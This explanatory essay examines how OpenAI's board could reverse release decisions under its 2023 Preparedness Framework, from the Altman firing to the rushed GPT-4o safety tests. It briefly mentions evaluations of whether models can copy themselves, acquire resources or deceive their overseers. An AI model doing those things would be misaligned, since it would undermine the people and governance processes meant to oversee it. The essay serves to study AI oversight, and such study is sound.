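# The OpenAI board's right to reverse safety decisions under the Preparedness Framework

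## Who decides on releases at OpenAI, and why the board was given a say in 2023

The Preparedness Framework is the set of rules that OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, publishes for measuring dangerous capabilities in its AI models and deciding what safeguards they need. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dates from 18 December 2023. It covers catastrophic risk, meaning any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill many people. Under the beta framework, the chief executive decides by default whether to release a model, and OpenAI's board of directors can reverse the decision.

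The OpenAI board, which has the right to reverse safety decisions under the Preparedness Framework, is an unusual board. Many of the reporters who covered the framework in 2023 described a different power from this right of reversal.

### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match or outdo people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its founders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing power, more than they could raise as a charity, so they set up a company, OpenAI LP, to take investors' money. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap, which for the first round of investors was 100 times their investment (OpenAI, 2019). Anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company,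 and every investor and employee signed an agreement that OpenAI's charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

The nonprofit controlled OpenAI through several legal entities. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, by Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, explains that the nonprofit owned a small company that acted as general partner of OpenAI LP, which gave it the power to manage the partnership. The same small company managed a further subsidiary in which Microsoft held a minority share, so Microsoft could invest $10 billion in 2023 and still have no vote on who ran OpenAI. The directors owed their legal duties to the nonprofit and its charitable purposes. The three law scholars warn that even the most careful structure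 achieves nothing unless the directors do their job.

In 2023 the only board that mattered was the nonprofit's. In October 2025 the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the company became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation still controls the company.

Sam Altman, the chief executive, had cited that board as a reason to trust him. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he told Bloomberg in June 2023. *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023) cited the remark in Wired six months later, after the board had fired him.

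### The firing and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman. OpenAI (2023) said he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the directors to do their work. The board also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as its chair. Fortune (2023) reported that within three days more than 700 of roughly 750 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board brought both men back and resigned. OpenAI agreed on 21 November to rehire Altman, and on 29 November it confirmed his return and a new board of three: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary; and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora and the only director to stay on. Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer.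 Altman regained his seat in March 2024, so the board has since included the person whose decisions it may reverse.

The dates only partly support the view that OpenAI added the reversal right to repair its governance after Altman's firing. The beta framework came out less than three weeks after the new board took over, and Altman and Taylor had both promised work on the governance structure in their messages to staff on Altman's return. Bloomberg's *OpenAI says board can overrule CEO on safety of new AI releases* called the right another sign that OpenAI was empowering its directors. But OpenAI had announced the team that wrote the framework in October, before the firing. Aleksander Madry, the MIT professor who led the team, told Bloomberg in December that they had worked out the details over the previous couple of months, and that the document mostly formalised what OpenAI already did.

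The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the November dispute for the new board, attributed it to a loss of trust between Altman and the directors. The dispute was not about a release, and according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm ruled out concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development as the cause. In the beta framework, OpenAI bases the board's right to reverse decisions on its position as "the ultimate governing body of OpenAI" and on its duty of oversight, and does not mention November. The crisis probably explains why so many people noticed the clause, but OpenAI has not said whether it also explains why the clause exists.

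### Four parties and one decision

Four parties take part in a decision under the framework. The Preparedness team runs the evaluations and writes up the findings. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints from across the company, reviews those findings and recommends what to do. OpenAI Leadership, which in the framework means the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, makes the decision. The board oversees Leadership and, where necessary, "may reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action". (In May 2024 the directors formed a Safety and Security Committee to advise the full board on such matters, as OpenAI (2024) announced.)

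Some reporters in December 2023 misdescribed the last step. Reuters' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023) correctly reported that executives decide and the board can reverse their decisions. The trade site Voicebot ran the headline *OpenAI Grants Board Veto Power* (2023). Thorbecke's CNN article, *OpenAI says board has final say on safety of new AI models*, described the board "vetoing" a deployment a few lines after quoting its "right to reverse decisions". Business Insider strayed furthest, reporting that the board rather than Altman would have final decision-making authority, directly above a quotation in which OpenAI called Leadership the decision-maker.

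OpenAI added to the confusion by describing Leadership as the "final decision-maker" in the same passage of the beta framework that gives the board the option to overrule it. The board has the "final say" in the sense that it can overrule Leadership whenever it chooses, but a release does not have to wait for the board's approval.

### Approval, veto and reversal

Three powers are in play here, and they differ in when the board acts and in what happens if it does nothing.

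If a release needs the board's approval, nobody may go ahead until the directors have said yes. With a veto, the directors can block someone else's decision before it takes effect, but the decision goes through if they don't act in time. With a right of reversal, they can overturn a decision that already stands, even after OpenAI has acted on it.

Suppose Leadership decides on a Monday to release a model that Thursday, and the three directors receive the safety findings on the Monday. One director thinks the tests look insufficient, another is satisfied, and the third is travelling and has not opened the file. By Thursday, the board has not voted.

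If a release needs the board's approval and the directors have not met, OpenAI cannot release the model. If the board has only a veto, OpenAI can release the model, and the directors lose their chance to block it. If the board has a right of reversal, OpenAI can also release the model, but the directors can still meet the following week and order OpenAI to withdraw it. By then customers will have had it for several days, and some will have built products on it. If OpenAI had published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone run a copy, the board could not recall the copies.

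If the board does nothing, the model is held back under an approval rule but released under a reversal rule. A tied vote has the same effect. Suppose a three-member board acts by majority, one director is absent, and the other two disagree. Under an approval rule, the motion to release fails and the model is held back. Under a reversal rule, the motion to stop the release fails and the model ships. A reversal rule therefore shifts the task of finding a majority from those who want the release to those who doubt it.

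The beta framework clearly lets the board reverse decisions rather than requiring its approval. It illustrates the process with two hypothetical cases, one about a model with a high risk of persuading people and one about a forecast of critical cybersecurity risk. In both, Leadership accepts the safety plan, the board "does not overrule" it, and the work proceeds without a board vote in favour.

The distinction between a veto and a reversal is less clear in practice than in the definitions. If the directors reverse a release decision before the model launches, they have in effect vetoed the launch. Bloomberg's wording, that the board can "hold back" a release, describes this case accurately. How often this can happen depends on how many days pass between the decision and the launch, and on whether the directors know during that time that a launch is pending.

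There are still decent reasons to prefer reversal to prior approval. Outside directors have other jobs, and a board that had to approve every model would either delay all of them or start approving them without scrutiny. Reversal also leaves responsibility with the people who have read the test results. And the board was never supposed to be the only barrier, since under the beta framework OpenAI could deploy only models whose risk, after safeguards, scored "medium" or below on a four-step scale. But Leadership also decides whether a model has met that requirement. The framework is meant to address catastrophic risks, and if Leadership misjudges one, a correction after release may come too late to help much.

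### What a written right adds

The board may not have needed any of this in writing. The nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, directors manage a corporation's business or direct those who do, unless the law or the corporation's charter provides otherwise. Delaware applies the same rule to corporations without stock, the usual form for a nonprofit. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that a boss in any organisation can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority exists only at the top. Since the board could dismiss Altman, it could surely have told him to postpone a product. WilmerHale agreed that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" when it fired him.

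On this view, the directors could already reverse safety decisions, and the reversal right could only change how likely they were to do so. The most important change was in what they were told. Directors cannot reverse a decision they have not heard about, and if they know far less than the chief executive, they will usually let it stand. In the beta framework, OpenAI promised that the board would receive the relevant documents "without needing to proactively ask", and it included the directors among the recipients of the Preparedness team's monthly report.

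The old board had lacked this. Several former directors testified before a jury in May 2026, in a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk had brought against the company for abandoning its charitable purpose. Toner testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Shivon Zilis, another former director, recalled that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a launch "without any semblance of board communication" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). McCauley said that the structure had depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra.

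None of the three was a neutral witness. Toner and McCauley sat on the board that fired Altman, and Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. But their complaint predates the lawsuit. The board gave it as its reason for firing Altman in November 2023, and WilmerHale later found that the board's statement accurately described the directors' reasons.

An episode from 2022 suggests that whether a board is informed can matter more than whether it has the power to approve releases or to reverse them. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint safety board to review models before release, a power closer on paper to approval than to reversal. Microsoft tested GPT-4, then unreleased, on Bing users in India without that board's clearance. Warren and Trahan, two members of the US Congress, noted in a letter to Altman that Microsoft at first denied the test and then admitted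 it. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises a New Yorker investigation, reports that McCauley heard of the test informally after a meeting of OpenAI's directors at which Altman had not mentioned it. The directors had no routine way of learning that the test had gone ahead without the required approval.

Publication also created an expectation outside the company. Since December 2023, a journalist or a senator has been able to cite the framework and ask OpenAI whether the directors saw the findings on a given model and what they did about them. This pressure is fairly weak, because OpenAI calls the framework a "living document" and can rewrite it, and because the beta framework provides for records that the board and staff can see but does not promise to tell the public about a reversal. People who had read only the headlines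 also expected the board to sign off on each model, which OpenAI had never offered.

Finally, the framework gives the board an occasion to act. Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers called as an expert, told the same jury that a nonprofit's board oversees its officers without managing the organisation, and that its main tasks include choosing the chief executive and, if necessary, dismissing him. Directors who see their role this way have few natural occasions to intervene in a single product decision. Under the framework, they receive a case about a particular model with a recommendation, and they can object to that decision without dismissing the chief executive.

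The directors fired Altman in November 2023, but the dismissal lasted only five days. Guest and Meaker quote a critic's reply to Altman's remark about the board: "they couldn't fire him, and that was bad". Delaying a model would threaten far less of what the employees had fought for, so the reversal of a safety decision might well hold even though the firing did not. The directors would still have to be willing to risk another fight with the staff. Two of the three who held the right to reverse decisions when OpenAI published it, Taylor and Summers, had their seats because the previous board had lost its fight with the staff.

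## The December 2023 framework: the route from a finding to the board

OpenAI's directors could reverse a decision only if they knew about it, and the governance section of the beta framework described how they were meant to learn of it.

### The scorecard and the monthly report

The Preparedness team kept a scorecard of risk in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and autonomy, which covers a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself or carry out AI research without human help. The team gave each area two ratings, each on a scale of "low", "medium", "high" and "critical". The pre-mitigation rating described the model without safeguards, including versions the team had trained for misuse to see the worst case, and the post-mitigation rating described the model with safeguards in place. A model's highest rating in any area determined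 its overall rating, so a model with three "low" ratings and one "high" counted as "high".

A model was rated "high" in biology if it could meaningfully help someone with one introductory university course to make a biological weapon. In cybersecurity, it had to find and demonstrate valuable ways into well-defended systems on its own, or carry out a whole attack from a detailed plan. In persuasion, it had to match "a country-wide change agent", which OpenAI did not define. OpenAI called its thresholds "speculative" and expected to keep refining them.

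Directors who saw only the ratings would have missed differences between models at the same risk level. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz distinguished a model that has just reached "medium" from one that has just failed to reach "high". He was mostly happy for OpenAI to release the first and definitely not the second. Both would appear on the scorecard as "medium", so a director would have to read the test results to tell them apart.

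The team had to send a monthly report to the advisory group, Leadership and the board. It covered current ratings, signs of misuse, forecasts of rising risk and any protective steps the team proposed. The advisory group's chair, Leadership and the board could each change how often the report came. OpenAI did not explain what would happen if Leadership wanted it quarterly and the board wanted it monthly, though presumably the board could reverse Leadership's decision, as it could any other.

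OpenAI was not quite consistent about who received the report first. In the detailed clause, the team sends it to all three parties. In the website summary that Mowshowitz quotes, the advisory group reviews all reports and sends them "concurrently to Leadership and the Board of Directors". Bloomberg, after talking to Aleksander Madry, the head of the team, also described the report going to the advisory group, which then sends its recommendations to Altman and the board. The difference matters because if the team writes to the directors directly, they see the findings before a group of Leadership's appointees has commented on them. The detailed clause is more specific, so it probably better reflects what OpenAI intended.

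Madry described the draft in public twice before OpenAI published it. On 6 December he told a US Senate forum, in his *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023), that an internal advisory body would "inform safety decisions". In a talk dated 9 December, *Preparedness @ OpenAI* (2023), he said his team would report monthly to that body and to leadership. He did not mention the board of directors on either occasion. This is weak evidence that OpenAI added the board late, since both accounts were short and Madry was mainly explaining a testing programme. The omission is still slightly odd, because he gave the talk in a session on governance and called the decision-making rules an important part of the document.

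The directors also depended on Madry's candour. He was one of a small group of OpenAI leaders who quit when the previous board fired Altman, and he returned when Altman did, according to *OpenAI lays out plan for dealing with dangers of AI*, an article in the Indianapolis business paper IBJ. He said in the same article that he believed the board took the risks of AI seriously. The new directors would get their evidence from someone who had resigned over their predecessors' decision to fire Altman, though nothing suggests that he would have softened a report.

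### The advisory group and the chief executive

A decision started with a "case", OpenAI's term for a proposal and the evidence behind it. The monthly report did not by itself require a decision. The Safety Advisory Group assessed the case, and its chair forwarded it to Leadership with reasons and a draft of possible next steps. The chair also had to share the case with the board. If the chair did this at the same time, as the website summary implies, the directors would have had the case while Leadership was still deciding. The directors got no other advance notice of a decision.

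Leadership chose the group's members and its chair. OpenAI promised to consult the board on these appointments, "as is common for important roles in general", so the directors could object to a candidate but not choose one. They could presumably have reversed an appointment, since it was also a decision by Leadership. Membership rotated every year, although Leadership could reappoint people for continuity. The chair made any final decisions the group needed. If most members thought a model was unsafe and the chair disagreed, the chair's view would go to Leadership, and OpenAI made no provision for sending a dissenting opinion with it.

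Madry said in his talk that the group would include people from product and research as well as from the safety teams. An audience member objected that a group made up entirely of OpenAI employees had an obvious selection bias. Madry agreed that groupthink was a danger, but replied that the group existed to guide OpenAI's internal governance and could still take outside advice.

OpenAI also asked the advisory group for safeguards "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while not compromising safety", and described a pause in development or deployment as a last resort that might be necessary. This is reasonable advice for engineers, who can often fix a problem without a pause. But a board that relied on the group to recommend a pause would probably have waited a long time.

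Leadership then made the final decision and oversaw any safeguards. It could reject the group's recommendation or decide without the group's participation. OpenAI stated the second power "for the avoidance of doubt", explaining that the group could not "filibuster", or block a decision by prolonging debate.

If Leadership used the filibuster rule to decide without the advisory group, there might be no case for the group's chair to copy to the board. The directors would then have to learn of the decision from the monthly report, OpenAI's internal records or Leadership itself. The framework's other clauses still entitled them to that information, but they would lack the one document that set an independent recommendation next to the decision.

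OpenAI provided a fast track for emergencies. If a severe risk developed quickly, the Preparedness team could ask the advisory group to process its report urgently, and the group's chair was to coordinate with Leadership on an immediate response. The fast-track clause does not mention the board. The directors kept their general rights to see documents and reverse decisions, but OpenAI assigned nobody to alert them. OpenAI also planned safety drills at least once a year to build "muscle memory" for emergencies, but did not specify whether directors would take part.

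### What the board had a right to know

OpenAI scattered the board's rights to information over several clauses. Put together, they gave the directors:

- the monthly report from the Preparedness team;
- a copy of each case that the chair of the advisory group forwarded to Leadership;
- "appropriate documentation" of decisions, without having to ask for it;
- sight of the framework itself, of reports and decisions, and of the audit trails;
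- the power to require further reports and information from Leadership;
- the power to request an audit, in which qualified outsiders would check the team's evaluations and the safeguards.

This was a large improvement for a board that had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. The right to receive documents without asking for them was probably the most valuable item.

The wording of each right was unclear in some way. OpenAI did not define "appropriate" or say who would judge it. It allowed "redactions as needed" in the reports and decisions that the board and staff could see, because some research teams keep their work from one another. The provision covers both groups, though OpenAI probably meant to redact only the employees' copies. One clause lets the board review "certain decisions taken", while another lets it "review decisions" without that qualifier.

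The right to an audit was weaker than it looks, because OpenAI put audits through its standard procedure, along with safety drills and access for outside researchers. Under that procedure, the group's chair recommended, Leadership decided and the board could overrule Leadership. If the directors wanted an audit that Leadership thought unnecessary, the directors would apparently have had to reverse Leadership's decision. OpenAI also doubted whether suitable auditors existed. Both of its worked examples include an audit only "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found".

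The framework did not provide the directors with any staff or technical advisers of their own. They could demand more information, but it would come from the people whose decision they were reviewing. An outside audit was the only exception. (OpenAI has since handed the routine oversight of these decisions to the board's Safety and Security Committee, in the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025.)

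### The safety baselines

Leadership was not free to decide whatever it liked. OpenAI set three conditions, which it called safety baselines. The first concerned theft. If a model reached or was likely to reach "high" before safeguards, OpenAI had to strengthen its security so that nobody could steal the model and strip the safeguards off. The other two limited what OpenAI itself could do:

- it could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation score was "medium" or below;
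- it could develop a model further only if its post-mitigation score was "high" or below.

If a model was heading for "critical", OpenAI also needed dependable evidence that the model would not start tasks at that level of danger unless someone explicitly told it to.

If a new model scores "high" in cybersecurity without safeguards, OpenAI can keep training it if security is tight enough, but cannot release it until safeguards bring the score down to "medium". Safeguards might include refusals, monitoring, or limiting access to trusted customers, an option OpenAI expressly listed. If the score without safeguards rises to "critical", OpenAI must bring it down to at least "high" before continuing with anything except safety work. Mowshowitz objected strongly to this last rule, arguing that a model which is "critical" without safeguards is already dangerous during training, and that OpenAI should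 stop before it creates one.

OpenAI defined deployment as releasing a technology "for external impact", so its own staff could use a "high" model inside the company without breaching the deployment rule. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) still listed the deployment and development limits as current in February 2025. OpenAI replaced them two months later.

The board could almost certainly have tightened these conditions. A score of "medium" allowed OpenAI to release a model but did not require it to. The directors could "mandate a revised course of action", a phrase broad enough to cover further tests, a smaller group of users or a delay, even for a model that had passed. The directors did not have to show that Leadership had broken a rule.

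It is less clear whether the board could have waived the limits. OpenAI wrote that "only" models at or below them could go ahead, and made no exception for the board. The board was also supposed to oversee decisions made "pursuant to" the framework, which suggests it had to follow the framework's rules when it reversed a decision. On this reading, the directors could not have ordered the release of a model that scored "high" after safeguards.

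In practice the directors had ways around the limit. A change to the scorecard was a decision under the framework, so the board could have changed a rating from "high" to "medium". Changes to the framework went through the same procedure, so the directors could also have moved the limit. And because OpenAI had adopted the framework voluntarily, a board determined to release a model could have abandoned it. Leadership could take any of these steps first, and they would stand unless the board intervened. That seems the more likely danger, because outside directors have little reason to push for the release of a risky model, while a chief executive with a launch date might well take an optimistic view of a borderline score.

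A waiver was possible because the board could reverse Leadership's decisions in either direction. It could stop a model that Leadership had approved, and it could in principle order the release of one that Leadership had held back.

Mowshowitz disliked this symmetry. He wanted a risky release to require the agreement of the Preparedness team, the advisory group, Leadership and the board, and he wanted each of them to have a "big red button" to halt things in an emergency. His example was the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA launched in 1986 against the advice of engineers who had no veto.

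The baselines partly address his point, since OpenAI had to hold a model back until it reached an acceptable score. But they only help if the score is right, and Leadership had the final word on the score unless the board overruled it. A better reply is that a veto affects who gets appointed. A chief executive who knows that the chair of the advisory group can stop any launch will probably look for a chair who is unlikely to do so, and OpenAI might end up with a less critical adviser than if the chair could only persuade. This reply doesn't apply to a veto for the directors, because Leadership did not appoint them.

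### Two hypothetical cases

At the end of the framework, OpenAI worked through two imaginary decisions. (The plain-text copy in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), part of an archive of AI laws and policies, leaves them out.)

In the first case, OpenAI has just trained a model, and the Preparedness team rates it "high" for persuasion before safeguards and includes its evidence in the monthly report. The chair of the advisory group accepts the rating, which triggers the limit on deployment and the requirement for stronger security, in this case against foreign disinformation groups. The Preparedness team consults other teams and draws up safeguards meant to bring the model down to "medium". The advisory group agrees, and the chair passes the matter to Leadership. Both Leadership and the board receive all the documents. Leadership accepts the rating and the plan, and the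 board "does not overrule the decision". The Preparedness team keeps testing and finds that the safeguards hold the risk at "medium", and an outside audit confirms this before OpenAI clears the model for release.

The board comes in surprisingly early. The directors leave in place a rating and a plan for safeguards before anyone knows whether the safeguards will work. Clearance for release, which most people would think of as the release decision, comes later, after more tests and the audit, and OpenAI did not mention the board at that stage. The directors would presumably have followed the results in the monthly reports, and they could have reversed the clearance too. But OpenAI did not promise to bring it to them as a separate decision.

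It is similarly unclear whether every model launch required a case. OpenAI's examples of what a case might propose included changes to the scorecard or the framework, changes to other processes and faster work on security, but not the launch of a particular model. A model that scored "medium" throughout might therefore have reached the public without any case going to the board, although Bloomberg and others understood the procedure to cover every release. OpenAI seems to have come to the same view, since it wrote in a later summary of its safety practices that the advisory group made recommendations "ahead of deployment".

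The second case concerns a forecast. The Preparedness team discovers a much more effective way of prompting a model. Its new estimates suggest that a model still to finish training will reach "critical" in cybersecurity within six months, meaning for instance that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in any software without human help. The team asks for the fast track. The advisory group accepts the forecast, and so does the chief executive. OpenAI must now stop training the model until it has safeguards that keep the risk at "high" or below, and must strengthen its security against the new kinds of thieves such a model would attract. The chief executive approves the group's plan, and the board "also does not overrule". Monthly tests then show that the safeguards are sufficient, and an audit confirms it before development continues. (OpenAI's last sentence breaks down: the audit comes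 before further development "can ensure", presumably a slip for "ensue".)

Six months is a long time for an emergency, enough for a board of busy outsiders to meet several times, read the forecasts and hire an expert. It would be a harder test of the fast track if the team discovered on a Friday that a model already in public use could do something dangerous, but OpenAI did not work through an example of that kind.

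In both examples, the team raises a concern, the group accepts it, Leadership approves the remedy and the board has no reason to act. OpenAI understandably chose cases in which its procedure works smoothly, but it never illustrated the power that made the news, the board's right to reverse decisions.

A small change to the first case shows what a reversal would have involved. In this version, the tests leave the advisory group unconvinced by the safeguards, and it recommends holding the model at "high". Leadership looks at the same results, decides that "medium" is fair and approves the release. The directors have the group's case, so they can see that Leadership has departed from it. They can demand an explanation, ask for an audit or order OpenAI to hold the model back. The framework provides for all of this, but it doesn't say how many directors must agree, how quickly they must act, or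 whether Leadership may launch the model while they are talking.

### What OpenAI left out

The framework's most consequential omission was a waiting period between Leadership's decision to release a model and the launch. OpenAI could have barred any launch until five working days after the directors received the case, a short delay compared with the months of training and testing that come first. Without such a rule, Leadership could approve a release and launch it the same day. The directors' chance of stopping a launch in advance therefore depended on the schedule, as the release of GPT-4o showed in May 2024.

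OpenAI also set no deadline for the board. One advantage is that the directors could still reverse a decision if evidence of misuse turned up a year after a release. But they also didn't have to review a case by any particular date. A decision would stand whether the board had reviewed and accepted it or had never looked at it, so the outcome alone would not show which had happened.

OpenAI also did not specify how many directors had to support a reversal, whether they had to hold a meeting, or whether the chief executive could vote on his own decision if he sat on the board. Altman had no seat in December 2023 but regained one three months later. The nonprofit's bylaws and Delaware law presumably filled some of this gap. Under Delaware's usual rule, a majority of the directors present at a valid meeting decides. Safety policies do not normally repeat such rules, so this omission is easier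 to excuse than the lack of a waiting period. Still, it would have helped to know whether one worried director could call an urgent meeting.

The board could reverse a decision "where necessary", but OpenAI did not define when a reversal was necessary. The phrase could be read narrowly, to cover only cases where Leadership has broken one of the baselines, or broadly, to cover any case where the directors think a reversal is necessary. The broad reading fits OpenAI's other wording better. Under the clause on audits and drills, the board can overrule Leadership "if needed", and OpenAI's website describes the board as holding "the right to reverse decisions" without any condition. The vagueness probably did not limit the board's legal power, but it may have made directors less willing to use it, since a director who wants to stop a launch can more easily point to a rule than defend a personal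 judgement against that of the company's own experts.

OpenAI also did not promise to tell the public if the board reversed a decision. Madry said in his talk that his team was thinking about releasing some version of its monthly reports, and OpenAI said on its website that it planned to "share updates externally", but both remarks concerned test results and general progress. There are fair reasons for discretion, since announcing that the board had blocked a model for helping with biological weapons would reveal that OpenAI had such a model. But a notice could have left out the sensitive details. Without a promise to disclose reversals, the directors could have reversed a decision without anybody outside OpenAI finding out, so the absence of any announced reversal is weak evidence that none took place.

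OpenAI had labelled the framework a beta and invited revisions, so some of these gaps may have been unfinished work. Within days of its publication, Mowshowitz raised similar doubts about the board, though he was pleased with the document overall and thought it better than he had expected. He welcomed the explicit power to overrule because it gave the directors an option other than firing the chief executive, but he asked how OpenAI would make sure they stayed informed and felt able to press the "overrule button".

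### "Veto" and "final say"

Most journalists skipped these questions and described the board's power in a word or two. SiliconANGLE's *New OpenAI safety team will have power to block high-risk developments* (2023) said in its first sentence that the directors had "veto power", but its headline gave that power to the safety team, which could not block anything. Gizmodo wrote that the board "still reigns supreme on all decisions" and that the company's leadership no longer had the final say. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, correctly explained that the chief executive can override the advisory group and that the board can overrule the chief executive. But it misreported the baselines by saying that OpenAI would not release a model that scored "medium" after safeguards, which was one level stricter than the actual limit.

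The board's right to reverse decisions was weaker than a veto in one respect, because the directors had a copy of the case but no guaranteed time to respond before a launch. It was also broader, because a veto can only block a plan, while the directors could replace Leadership's plan with their own by ordering more tests, different safeguards or a narrower release.

"Final say" is more accurate, and there is a respectable argument for it. Mowshowitz observed that if one party decides and another can always overrule it, then in theory the second party decides. The theory assumes that the second party looks at every decision and can easily act on each one. OpenAI's directors would have had to notice a problem in documents written by other people, call a meeting, find a majority and contradict the chief executive, all before the launch if they wanted to prevent any harm.

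In its later summary of safety practices, OpenAI described the board's role more modestly, as oversight, and left final decisions to the company's leaders.

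## GPT-4o in May 2024: how much time a reversal would have had

On 13 May 2024 OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model for ChatGPT that works with text, sound and images. The Washington Post reported that July, in an article that the Sun Journal republished, that this was the company's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's staff ran the final tests in about a week, after its leaders had already set the launch date. The directors would have had very little time to reverse the decision to release the model before the launch.

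### About a week of tests

Three people familiar with the launch told the Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry the tests. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

A representative of the Preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, gave a milder account. He agreed that the evaluations took place in a single week and that the timing had been "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them. He had expected the problem and spoke in April to company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. In the weeks before the launch, the team rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities. It also warned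 the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, reported nine days of testing and said some people worked more than 20 hours a day. One of their sources said safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches when they asked, but this time she said the date could not change. Google planned to show new AI features at its I/O conference on 14 May, and OpenAI wanted to launch first. According to Kahn and colleagues, OpenAI had not entirely finished or verified its safety testing by the launch. The safety team had only a preliminary assessment that the model was safe to release.

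The two accounts differ on whether the tests were complete. Both could be roughly right if the team ran every test in time but had not finished checking the results. OpenAI told Fortune that only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates. Spokesperson Lindsey Held told the Post that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged the launch was stressful.

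Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman "personally overruled his safety team" and compressed months of testing into a week. The press reports do not support this version. In Fortune's account, Murati refused the extra time, and the objections that Altman pushed past concerned a later model, o1. The difference matters for the board because, if Altman had rejected a recommendation from SAG, the directors should have received a case that showed the disagreement. Nobody has reported that SAG recommended against releasing GPT-4o.

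### A borderline "medium"

SAG did recommend a rating, which OpenAI published with the evidence in its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) on 8 August, 87 days after the launch. Before safeguards, SAG considered the model a borderline "medium" for persuasion and "low" in the other three areas, which made it "medium" overall. The beta framework barred deployment only if a model was rated above "medium" after safeguards. GPT-4o therefore qualified for release even without safeguards, which is OpenAI's best defence and a good one.

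Most of the results were not close to a "medium" rating. GPT-4o solved 19% of high-school-level hacking challenges and 1% of professional ones, and it failed all 100 attempts at tasks involving copying itself and acquiring resources. The exception was persuasion, which OpenAI tested by measuring how far articles and chatbots produced with GPT-4o shifted people's opinions on political topics, compared with articles by professional writers. The model was no more persuasive overall, but it did better than the human writers in three of twelve comparisons, which was just enough for a "medium".

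OpenAI's staff had also evaluated the model throughout its development, before the week of testing that OpenAI called a "final sweep". According to the Post, even many of the employees who were dismayed by the rush had expected GPT-4o to pass. After the launch, two outside organisations tested the model for OpenAI. METR ran it on 86 tasks and found no significant increase in autonomous abilities over GPT-4, and Apollo Research thought it unlikely that the model could deceive its overseers with catastrophic results.

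OpenAI has also pointed to its outside red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave. It stated in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 of them had worked on GPT-4o before launch, with access "several months before deployment". But they started in early March, about ten weeks before the launch on 13 May, and continued until late June. A week after the launch, OpenAI put the number of outside experts at more than 70. The later figures probably cover the period up to the release of the voice features, which OpenAI had held back. Much of the red teaming concerned speech, so it doesn't resolve the complaint that OpenAI rushed its tests for catastrophic risk.

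The persuasion rating is harder to settle. According to a source who spoke to Kahn and colleagues, a safety researcher found after the launch that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold, and told others at the company that its risk might be "high". If the researcher was right, the public was using a model that OpenAI's rules barred from deployment. OpenAI replied that a methodological flaw in the later tests had produced the higher ratings. In a statement to Axios, quoted in *OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit* (2024), it repeated that the model "did not reach high risk levels".

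Outsiders cannot check this, because OpenAI has not published the later tests and did not discuss them in the system card's section on persuasion. Rating a model "high" when it belongs at the bottom of "medium" would be an error of a whole level, which makes a faulty test plausible, but a hurried first evaluation could be faulty too.

### What the directors knew

None of these accounts shows that the board received the findings before 13 May. The Post mentioned a newly created "board of advisers" that receives a scorecard of risks, but it meant SAG, not the directors. OpenAI's account of the review in the system card mentions SAG but not the board.

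OpenAI came closest to addressing the question on 21 May, in the summary of its safety practices that gave the board oversight. It described the general procedure there but did not disclose whether any director had read anything about GPT-4o.

At least one director knew about the launch, since Altman had rejoined the board in March. The public record doesn't show whether the others knew. They may well have received the case, because the beta framework required SAG's chair to share it with them, and OpenAI had no particular reason to announce that the chair had done so. It is equally possible that they received the case after the launch, or that nobody prepared one.

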